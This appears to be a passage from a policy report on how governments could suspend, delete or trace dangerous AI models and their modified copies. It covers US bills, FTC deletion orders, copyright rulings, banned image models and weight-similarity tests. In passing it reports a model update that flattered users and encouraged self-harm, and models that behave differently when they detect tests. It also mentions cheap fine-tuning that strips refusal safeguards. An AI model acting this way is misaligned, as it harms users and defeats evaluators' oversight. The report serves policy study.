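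The July text makes these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it arguably did in June. Developers would get a clearer procedure with a hearing, but the government would lose a tool that, whatever its legal problems, explicitly covered transfers of the models to anyone abroad.

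The FRONTIER Act would also do more than the Kill Switch Act to alert the government when a copy escapes. It would require developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident. The Kill Switch Act's list of incidents does not include ordinary theft by a person, so under that bill the government might not learn of a stolen copy until it caused harm.

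### Courts, licences and the newer bills

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, before the model could be stopped. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the draft bars every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model.

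Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The draft requires the judge to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model running. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

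Anthropic would understandably want a judge involved after June, when it lost two products within hours on a disputed legal theory, before any court had examined the evidence. A court-approved ban might also last longer, because the developer would have fewer grounds to challenge it. But a court case takes time and warns the developer. A less cooperative company could sell or move the weights during weeks of hearings, before the judge ruled. The judge could reduce that risk by freezing transfers at the start of the case.

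Three newer proposals would leave more of the decision with the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could pass its own rules on copies. Congress has passed none of them, and any that it does not pass by early January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

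The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Hashim and colleagues do not say whether it keeps the July text's provisions on successors and altered models, which would probably do more than anything else in that text to keep an order effective.

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt models almost immediately, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, describes a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. These evaluators might well know which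 customers had a company's weights, which a regulator would urgently need to know when an order was issued.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could discourage Firm A from handing out copies. If that liability continued after a sale, Firm A might have to pay for damage done by M at Firm B, so it would have good reason to keep the weights or demand a means of switching them off. If the liability ended with the sale, Firm A could pass on the risk along with the model, which would make selling a risky model more attractive.

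The MONITOR Act would instead require approval before anyone could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Requiring approval in advance would help with companies like Firm B. Under an emergency power, a model is legal until the government orders otherwise, so the government may need a new order for each new seller. Under the Act, a seller would break the law as soon as it put an unapproved model on the market, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove again that the model is dangerous.

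How well this works for variants depends on which changes require a new approval. If every fine-tuned version needs one, the regulator could face thousands of applications, most of them for harmless customer-service bots. If small changes don't need one, Firm B could buy an approved model, train away its safeguards at little cost and sell the result under the original approval.

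## Can a company be made to delete a model and everything built from it?

The laws and bills described so far would mostly stop a model from running but leave its weights in place. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further since 2019 by ordering a series of companies to delete models and whatever they had derived from them, a remedy also known as algorithmic disgorgement. These orders are broad, but they all punish the misuse of people's data, and none was issued because a model was dangerous in itself. They also rely heavily on the company's own statement that it has complied.

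### What the FTC has ordered

The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users and trained algorithms on it to target advertisements. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to destroy the data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from it. This wording would cover a fine-tuned variant of a model and probably a distilled one. The company also had to give the FTC a sworn list of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it.

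By then, little of the company was left to carry out the order. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. The FTC's settlements with two individuals may have mattered more. They required Alexander Nix, the former chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the data-collecting app, to destroy the data and the algorithms. Otherwise, either man could have kept a copy and started again with a new company.

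The FTC's 2021 *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum, a photo app company, 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" its users' face data. Everalbum had also developed its face recognition for business customers, but the deletion clause did not require it to contact them or get any copies back.

The Everalbum wording is also less clear about distillation. During the 90 days it had to delete its old model, the company could have used that model to generate training examples for a new one, then argued that it built the new model from the old one's output and not from the photos.

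WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled in 2022 over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's information without their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models developed with that information. A court approved the order on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC. Its clause on models, quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), is almost identical to Everalbum's. According to a commentary on the legal news site JD Supra, there was no indication of what algorithms WW had, if any.

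The Rite Aid order went furthest in making a company track down copies. The parties signed it in December 2023 and a judge entered it in February 2024. Besides the five-year ban on facial recognition, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) required Rite Aid to identify every outside party, except government bodies, that had received the images or models derived from them. Rite Aid had to send each one the complaint and the order, tell it to delete the material, demand written confirmation that it had done so, and forward the replies to the FTC. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy proceedings at the time, but the case could go ahead because American bankruptcy law lets regulators keep enforcing the law against a bankrupt company.

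| Order | Models to destroy | Copies held by others | Deadline and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | "algorithms or equations" originating from the data, even in part | Sworn list of recipients, but no duty to make them delete | 10 days from the order's effective date, sworn statement within 30 |
| Everalbum | Models developed "in whole or in part" with users' face data | No duty in the deletion clause | 90 days, sworn statement |
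| WW/Kurbo | Models developed "in whole or in part" with children's data | No duty in the clause on models | 90 days, sworn statement |
| Rite Aid | "models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from customers' images | Trace recipients, tell them to delete, demand confirmation | 45 days, sworn statement, recipients' replies |

Even the Rite Aid order only required the company to send recipients a letter asking for deletion. A recipient that ignored the letter would not have violated the order unless it was acting together with Rite Aid. But the FTC would have known who the recipient was and could have opened a case against it.

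*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes several later orders with similar wording and some weaker ones. The camera company Ring had to delete affected models "unless such deletion is technically infeasible", so a company under such an order could argue that deletion is infeasible. Amazon, which had kept recordings of children's voices from its Alexa devices, had to stop using them for new models but did not have to delete any existing ones.

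Cambridge Analytica never answered the FTC's complaint and the other companies settled, so the FTC has not had to defend in court its power to order deletion. Wilf-Townsend thinks the power probably exists, as part of the FTC's general authority to seek injunctions. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that this authority does not let the FTC recover money for past wrongs, but deleting a model involves no payment and limits what the company can do in future. A company whose main product was at stake would have much more reason to challenge an order than Everalbum did.

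### When destroying a model is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule. If any part of the training data was unlawful, the whole model has to go, however little that part contributed. This probably did no injustice to Cambridge Analytica or Everalbum, whose specialised models seem to have owed most of their value to the unlawful data. But it could be absurd for a large general model. Wilf-Townsend imagines that it had been unlawful to train GPT-4 on the complete works of Shakespeare, which run to 884,647 words. At the usual rate of 100 tokens for 75 words, and with GPT-4's reported training set of 13 trillion tokens:

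884,647 × 100 ÷ 75 ≈ 1,180,000 tokens

1,180,000 ÷ 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000009%

Under the FTC's wording, that would be enough to condemn the model. So would a single unlawfully used blog post.

The comparison with disgorgement does not justify deleting a model and everything built from it. In ordinary disgorgement, a wrongdoer gives up only the profit attributable to the wrong, which courts try to calculate, whereas deletion takes everything, however much of it came from the wrong. It also gives private claimants a threat far greater than their losses, because a company whose business depends on one model might pay almost anything to keep it. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that incorporate its articles. The Copyright Act allows a court to order this but does not require it.

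Wilf-Townsend proposes that a judge start with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If it was most of the value, deletion is usually fair. If it was a small part, the judge would consider three more things:

- **Culpability.** Repeated or knowing violations favour deletion. Good faith counts against it, for instance if a developer relied on a supplier's assurance that a dataset was lawful.
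- **Hardship.** The judge compares the harm of keeping the model with the harm of destroying it, including harm to third parties. Courts already do this when someone has accidentally built a few inches over a neighbour's boundary. They often make the builder pay and let the building stand.
- **Alternatives.** Filters, further fine-tuning or a compulsory licence fee may deal with the harm at a lower cost. So might "machine unlearning", which tries to remove particular information from a trained model, though current methods do so imperfectly and can make the model worse.

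This test is clearly better than "no bad bytes", although estimating what one dataset added to a model would be difficult in middling cases. It is less useful for a model like M, which the regulator wants to remove because of what it can do. The share of M's value that came from unlawful data might be zero, in which case the FTC's orders would offer no precedent. The remaining factors, hardship and alternatives, would often favour suspension over deletion. Anthropic's models could return after the June order because nobody had destroyed them. If a regulator had ordered deletion and then changed its mind, the developer would have lost the full cost of training.

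The argument for deletion is stronger if M is so dangerous that nobody should run it again. A suspended model can still leak, or a later government can release it. Deleting it removes those risks for the copies the company gives up, but not for any that it has lost or hidden.

### Proving that no copy is left

An inspector can confirm that a model file has gone from a particular server but cannot prove that no other copy exists. All the available methods make hiding a copy riskier, but they don't rule it out. For example, the inspector can compute a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the weights file before the company deletes it, then search the servers for any file with the same hash. This search covers only the machines that the inspector knows about, and a 500 GB model fits on a portable drive. Even on a known machine, the search would miss a copy that had been encrypted or had a single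 weight changed, because its hash would be different.

A sworn statement lets the regulator prosecute the signer for lying. That threat can deter an executive with a career to protect, but it has little effect on a company that is about to disappear. The statement also covers only what the signer knows, so an executive could honestly swear that the company had deleted M while unaware of a backup that an engineer made a year earlier.

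Storage and access logs can reveal copies that the signer has forgotten or never knew about. They might show that someone sent 500 GB to an outside address a week before the order. However, the company keeps the logs and could edit them, and they can't be used to trace a copy after it leaves the company's systems. Logging also has to begin before any copying takes place. Everalbum had to keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance, but only from the date of the order, and someone might already have made copies by then.

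Inspection lets the regulator check compliance without relying on the company's summary. The Cambridge Analytica order gave the FTC access to computers and passwords. Under the Everalbum order, the FTC could demand records within ten days, interview staff who agreed to talk, and pose as a customer or supplier. An undercover customer might well discover that a company was still selling a model it had been ordered to delete, but would not discover a copy kept unused in storage.

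A whistleblower could reveal that a company kept a model it was ordered to delete. Hiding and using a large model usually takes several people, any of whom might report it. The FTC's order against Everalbum made this more likely, perhaps unintentionally. The company had to give the order to its managers and to everyone with managerial responsibility for the relevant work, and collect signed receipts. It also had to keep contact details for people who worked on anything the order covered and record why any of them left. The FTC could therefore have found former employees who knew what the company was supposed to delete, including some who resented the company.

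Developers could also make deletion easier to verify by storing a model's weights only in encrypted form and keeping the key in tamper-resistant hardware. Destroying the key would then make every encrypted copy useless, and the inspector would need to check one device instead of every disk. But chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so someone who copied them in that form would have a version that works without the key.

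### Does the problem follow the model to a new holder?

The FTC's orders apply to the company's "successors and assigns" and to people who knowingly act with it. As Wilf-Townsend notes, American court orders do not normally bind anyone else, so an order to Meta to delete its open-weight Llama model would not cover the millions of copies that other people have. The alternative is to treat the model itself as tainted, so that each new holder has its own legal problem. European privacy law and copyright law both partly do this.

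The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. Under the opinion, a company's duties when it deploys a model developed by another company depend on whether people's personal data can still be extracted from the model. If it can, the company should first make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. How thorough the assessment has to be depends on the risks, and a published ruling against the developer would be hard to overlook. If the chance of extracting personal data is insignificant, the model counts as anonymous, and privacy law doesn't apply to running it even if the training was unlawful.

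The opinion also accepts that a regulator may order a company to erase the model itself. Firm B could therefore face its own deletion order if it bought M without asking questions and M had memorised personal data. But Firm B could avoid the order by removing the data, which would leave M's dangerous abilities intact. Deletion orders based on personal data are therefore not much help against a model that is dangerous for other reasons.

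In copyright, the main question is whether the weights contain a copy of the works used in training. Two courts answered it differently within a week. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that fixing them in the weights was itself copying, even though no single weight holds a line of text. The judgment was open to appeal.

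A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled against the picture agency Getty Images in its case against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. It still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or dealt in. The judge rejected this claim because Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any copyright works", as quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*.

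The two rulings conflict less than they seem to because the facts differed. In the Munich case, the model reproduced lyrics almost word for word, while the London judge found that the model before her stored no works. She also accepted that an "article" can be intangible, according to Wilkins (2025) in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. So a model that did store copies might be an infringing article in Britain too. Firm B could then be liable for importing or dealing in M if it knew, or had reason to believe, that M was an infringing copy. A letter from the copyright owner might give it that reason.

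Getty has appealed, arguing that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the works it was trained on (Tobitt, 2025). The judge who gave permission to appeal thought the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the case was about to go before the Court of Appeal. If Getty wins, a model brought into Britain could be an infringing copy even if no one could extract a picture from it. The appeal will not settle whether the training was lawful, because Getty withdrew that claim.

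Another European case concerns only a model's answers. An adviser to the EU's top court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini system reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A company can often address such liability by filtering the answers, so a court has less reason to order the weights destroyed.

### Weights as evidence

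Deleting a model that has caused harm destroys evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require a company to preserve the weights for investigators. Victims may also need the weights to prove their case.

The FTC's orders deal with the conflict by postponing deletion. Everalbum could keep material that a government agency had requested or that it needed to preserve for a lawsuit. It had to tell the FTC exactly what it was keeping and why, and then swear that it had deleted this material within 30 days after the obligation to keep it ended. If the British privacy regulator was holding Cambridge Analytica's data, the company had ten days to delete it after getting it back.

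Letting a company keep a model as evidence for pending lawsuits is sensible for a photo app's face recognition model. For a dangerous model, it could leave the weights with the company for years, because lawsuits are slow and new ones may begin before the old ones end. It would be safer for the company to give one sealed copy to a court or regulator and delete its own immediately. That copy could still leak, and the custodian would need security as good as a leading developer's, which few courts have. A regulator could also use the copy to check whether a suspicious model derives from the original, since many of the tests for this require the original's weights for comparison.

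## What is left of an order once the weights are public?

Once anyone can download a model, no order can get every copy back. An order can still make the model harder to find, and it can stop most established companies from selling access to it. Whether that is enough depends on whether the regulator wants no copy to exist, few people to use the model, or no business to profit from it.

Most of the evidence comes from image models adapted to make sexual pictures, and from websites enforcing their own rules rather than government orders. Many of these models are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small sets of extra weights that a user adds to a general image model. They are much easier to store and share than a language model of 500 GB or more, so this evidence probably overstates how widely a large banned model would spread.

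### No copy exists

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can roll back all the existing copies of a model after its developer publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

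In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA language model only with approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Copies kept circulating after Meta demanded their removal from some sites.

If M's weights are public, ordering Firm A to delete them may be counterproductive. Firm A could no longer study M's weaknesses or help identify variants, and everyone else would keep their copies.

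### Few people use it

Removing a model from the main download sites deters some people. The best-documented case is Civitai, a site for sharing image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models there that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", a tag that nearly always meant the model produced realistic pictures of a particular person. Users downloaded these models 14,908,183 times between November 2022 and December 2024, or about 433 times each. The researchers also checked a sample of popular image models by hand, and 96% of the roughly 2,000 deepfake models in it depicted women.

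Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Uploaders had a short time before the models disappeared, and users spent it copying them to Hugging Face. Some shared a program that uploaded models in batches. Two University of Zurich researchers, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models. Their list helped a journalist find over 5,000 of these on Hugging Face by July, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a tenth of the deleted models, but people may have kept many of the others on their own computers or on other sites.

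The copies on Hugging Face had names like "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. People had to know about a separate website where they could search by a model's old name, old link or hash. This fits the judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that removal hinders casual users but not motivated ones. However, a casual user who heard about the website could find a copy with one search. Hugging Face could also have used the hashes to find unaltered copies on its own servers.

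Later studies found that such archives had become an important source of banned models. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, spent 41 days monitoring a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual images, often of people they know. They collected links to 1,451 models that the publishers described as sexually explicit. Nearly all the links led to one archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models that were shared at least once through that site, but people could still download them.

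Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) looked at a much broader group of models in *Monet*. They searched eight sharing sites for 99 terms connected with prohibited content and used GPT-5 to classify the results from their descriptions. GPT-5 was 90% accurate on a sample of 500 labelled by human experts. They found 23,947 models that at least one major site's rules prohibited or restricted. Most were for sexual content or copied fictional characters, and only 935 depicted real people. An archive site with no published content policy listed 8,318 of them, and Civitai had already banned 997 of those, about 12%.

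The 12% is much lower than the 63%, probably because Cui and colleagues started from models that forum users recommended to each other. More than half of those imitated a particular person, which Civitai no longer allowed at all.

Wang and colleagues also report that 41% of their models were copies or listings of models from another site. This figure needs some care because the archive lists only models from elsewhere, so all 8,318 of its entries count. Without the archive:

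(9,760 − 8,318) ÷ (23,947 − 8,318) = 1,442 ÷ 15,629 ≈ 9%

Most of the copying went through a single archive site, which might make it easier to stop. The archive keeps many of its files on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could remove these files without the archive's cooperation. But it would have to inspect the files themselves, because four-fifths of the folders containing them had a blank description or none.

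People who can't find a banned model in one place may look elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) records a brief rise in the sharing of models and related tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's ban. The timing suggests that some users had moved there, but doesn't prove it.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied a similar shift after MrDeepfakes, a leading site for deepfake pornography, shut down in May 2025. It closed when a service provider dropped it, a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. They followed three other forums for 48 weeks and used the forums' other pornographic sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the new law and the closure. Actual activity was at or above the estimate on all three, and the increase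 lasted.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved the activity without reducing it. It is plausible that the activity moved, although on one forum the increase began before either event. Their claim that it did not shrink is less certain. They did not subtract the activity that ended when MrDeepfakes closed, so the total could have fallen even as the other forums grew.

Users may also stop needing the banned models. Cui and colleagues found that about 56% of the AI-made sexual images and videos on the 4chan board depicted people who were not celebrities. Newer tools can work from a single photograph, so users don't have to train a model on the victim first. Removing every celebrity model would leave those tools available.

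### No business profits from it

Once a model's weights are public, an order is most likely to work against companies that sell access to the model. These companies have to be visible to customers, so regulators can find them too. They also have staff, bank accounts and servers that an order can target.

Without an order, companies sell models that the main sharing sites restrict. Wang and colleagues searched the catalogues of two firms that run image models for customers and found 3,930 entries that matched their collection, all but two of them at one firm. Breaking a website's rules is not necessarily illegal, and the study doesn't mention any order against either firm. A regulator with the legal power to ban these models could probably get them removed from the catalogues quickly.

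Individual sellers would be harder to stop. Wang and colleagues found 668 linked models whose descriptions directed people to a price list for custom models and examples from 914 completed commissions. A regulator might do better to approach the payment firms these sellers use than to pursue each seller.

A business that uses M only internally is also hard to detect. The bank does not advertise its copy, and its accounts might not show which model it used. An employee might report it, and a bank has too much to lose to ignore a clear ban, but a small company might take the risk.

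Stopping commercial sales of a large language model would also greatly limit its use, because running one at home is slow and most people would rather pay a company for access. If no company offered M, its users would mostly be people with suitable hardware and enough interest to set it up. Stopping sales would limit the use of image models less, because they often run on an ordinary gaming computer.

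The main objection to such a ban is that it would hurt law-abiding users most. One advantage of open-weight models is that their providers can't change them or shut them down, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes. A hospital might choose one for that reason and to keep patient data on its own servers. If the ban covered private use, the hospital would have to give up M, while criminals could ignore the ban and keep their copies. A regulator could reduce this harm by banning only the sale of access, but the hospital would then still have a dangerous model.

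### What happens to the safeguards

The June order against Anthropic ended after the company trained a new filter for Fable. Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily disable any filter that runs alongside an open-weight model, so a new filter would not work for M if its weights were public.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but people can undo this training cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed it from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing power. Some newer models refuse little to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and on biology tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught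 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A regulator deciding whether to ban an open-weight model should therefore test what the model can do without safeguards.

Researchers have tried to build protection into the weights, for example by training models to resist harmful fine-tuning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI used some of these protections in its gpt-oss models and reported that even versions fine-tuned for misuse stayed below its thresholds for high capability. But Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

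Filtering the training data seems more promising. If a developer removes documents about dangerous biology before training, the model has less harmful knowledge for anyone to extract later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training.

The results of filtering training data are mixed, however. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, but another team found it ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general habits such as rudeness. It may not suit hacking at all, because defenders need much of the same knowledge. Computing power is less of an obstacle. One team's filter used under 1% of the computing power needed for training, although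 it also threw out many harmless documents.

None of this helps with a model that is already public. If M learned something dangerous in training, a successor trained on better-filtered data would not change the copies people already have. This is one reason to consider controls before release.

### How soon other models catch up

Even if everyone obeyed an order against M, other models would eventually reach the same level. Open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Moonshot model scored 55 on a combined index in October, when the top closed model scored 58.

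The gap is larger on some tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months using slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six on public ones. Developers may train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests could understate the gap.

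These figures limit what an order against a closed model can achieve. Suppose M is the best closed model in the world and the US government suspends it under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The order could last 135 days before its first renewal. If the gap stayed at 93 days, an open-weight model as capable as M would appear about six weeks before that renewal. The order would probably keep M's cybersecurity abilities out of general circulation for a few months longer. That could still be valuable if software companies used the time to fix the vulnerabilities that M could find.

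Rapid progress partly helps a regulator that has banned an open-weight model. Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, less than four months after it published those of Kimi K3. If Kimi K3 were banned, most people would have little reason to hunt for a copy when they could legally download a better model. The ban might therefore appear to work even if it did little to reduce the danger, because the newer model could have the same harmful abilities.

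The older model can still do harm after a better one appears. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity, could exploit security flaws in Firefox. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Hardware will also become less of a barrier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. If that continues, an order that made M hard to use by keeping it off commercial servers would lose much of its effect after about a year, since people could run an equally capable model at home.

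## When is a modified model still the banned model, and how can anyone tell?

An order that covers altered copies of M needs a rule for which models count as M and a way to check whether a given model is one of them. The European Commission's rule on modified models is meant to decide who has legal duties, and it would miss most harmful changes. Technical tests work better. An investigator with the weights of both models can usually link a fine-tuned copy to its source with almost no doubt. The evidence is weaker if the suspect model is available only as an online service, and weaker still if somebody distilled it from M's answers.

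### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and, if the model is powerful enough, to assess and reduce its risks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model takes on these duties as its provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may currently reach that level, and its *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not.

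The guidelines also give a formula for estimating the computing power used to train some large language models: 6 × parameters × training tokens. Suppose M has one trillion parameters and Firm A trained it on 15 trillion tokens.

6 × 10¹² × 15 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

One third of that is 3 × 10²⁵. Suppose the bank fine-tunes M on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

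6 × 10¹² × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The bank has used one five-millionth of the threshold. To cross it, the bank would have to train M on more than 5 trillion tokens. (If the bank could neither find out nor estimate how much computing power Firm A had used, a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ would apply, which it would reach at roughly 560 billion tokens.)

A change that takes little compute could easily be more dangerous than one that takes a lot. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result for ordinary users to run. Training the model on another 5 trillion tokens might only improve its Finnish.

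The one-third rule works badly for a ban, though it is reasonable for its own purpose, since a firm that adapts a model to write appointment letters should not have to take on a developer's duties. The Commission addresses a recall to the provider, and a bank that removed M's safeguards with a million tokens would not normally be one. Firm B could also use the rule by fine-tuning M lightly and arguing that Firm A is still the provider. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, and Firm B bought M ready-made.

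Under the Commission's guidelines, the one-third figure is only an indicator, and removing safeguards could significantly change a model's systemic risk even if it takes little compute. But the guidelines are not binding, so a court might disagree.

Firm A would find it harder to argue that a modified M is a different model. The European Commission treats anything a provider does to its own model after the start of the main training run as development of the same model. If Firm A fine-tuned, compressed and renamed M, the Commission would therefore still consider it M.

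### Descent, capability or function

A regulator could define the banned variants by where they came from, what they can do or what people use them for.

A definition by descent covers every model whose weights derive from M's, however much they were changed. The July text of the FRONTIER Act mostly takes this approach. The regulator doesn't have to prove again that each variant is dangerous, but the definition also covers harmless descendants, such as a version of M cut down until it can do little besides customer service.

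A definition by capability covers any model that reaches a set level on a test of the dangerous ability, such as writing working cyberattacks. This definition is the closest to the reason for the ban, but the ability is hard to measure. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues recommend testing what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them, which is much more work than testing the model as released. They also note that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The order would also cover more unrelated models as other developers caught up with M.

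A definition by function covers a particular use of a system, such as facial recognition in the Rite Aid order. An inspector can often see what a shop's system does without examining its weights. But M can do thousands of jobs, and people who use it for the forbidden one will try to hide that use.

The table compares the one-third rule with the first two definitions.

| Model | Over the one-third line? | Covered by descent? | Covered by capability? |
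|---|---|---|---|
| M with its safeguards cheaply removed | No | Yes | Yes |
| M trained on 6 trillion more tokens | Yes | Yes | If the dangerous ability remains |
| Customer-service bot cut down from M | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Model distilled from M's answers | Rule doesn't fit, as nobody modified M | No | If it learned the dangerous ability |
| Rival model trained from scratch | Rule doesn't fit | No | If it is as capable as M |

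The best option probably combines descent and capability. An order could ban every descendant of M by default and exempt any whose holder shows that the dangerous ability is gone. The customer-service bot could then stay in use, and the regulator would not have to evaluate hundreds of variants before acting. This only works if the regulator can prove descent.

### Comparing weights and activations

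Before training a model from scratch, a developer sets the network's weights to random numbers. Someone who fine-tunes M starts from M's trained weights instead, so the variant keeps traces of M's random starting point. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models are related.

The obvious method is to measure how far apart the two sets of weights are, but earlier researchers had found that related models are sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues looked at the order of the units instead. Each layer of a network contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary. A developer could shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing any of the model's answers. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the order alone. The test therefore works as follows:

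1. Take a layer of M and the same layer of the suspect model.
2. Pair each unit in M with the most similar unit in the suspect, using every unit once.
3. Check whether the pairs keep their order, with M's first unit matching the suspect's first unit, and so on.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of finding at least that much order if the models were unrelated.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

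Ten units in one model can be paired one-to-one with ten in another in 3,628,800 ways, and only one of these keeps the units in the same order. One layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 such units, so unrelated models will practically never match well by chance.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. All 69 related pairs had p-values close to zero. One of the related models, Llemma, had 750 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2's original training, or 37.5% of the original amount. That puts it past the Commission's one-third threshold, but the test still easily linked it to Llama 2. The method also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

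The researchers also checked for false alarms by training two models on the same data from different random starting points. They compared the pair at four stages with four versions of the test. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

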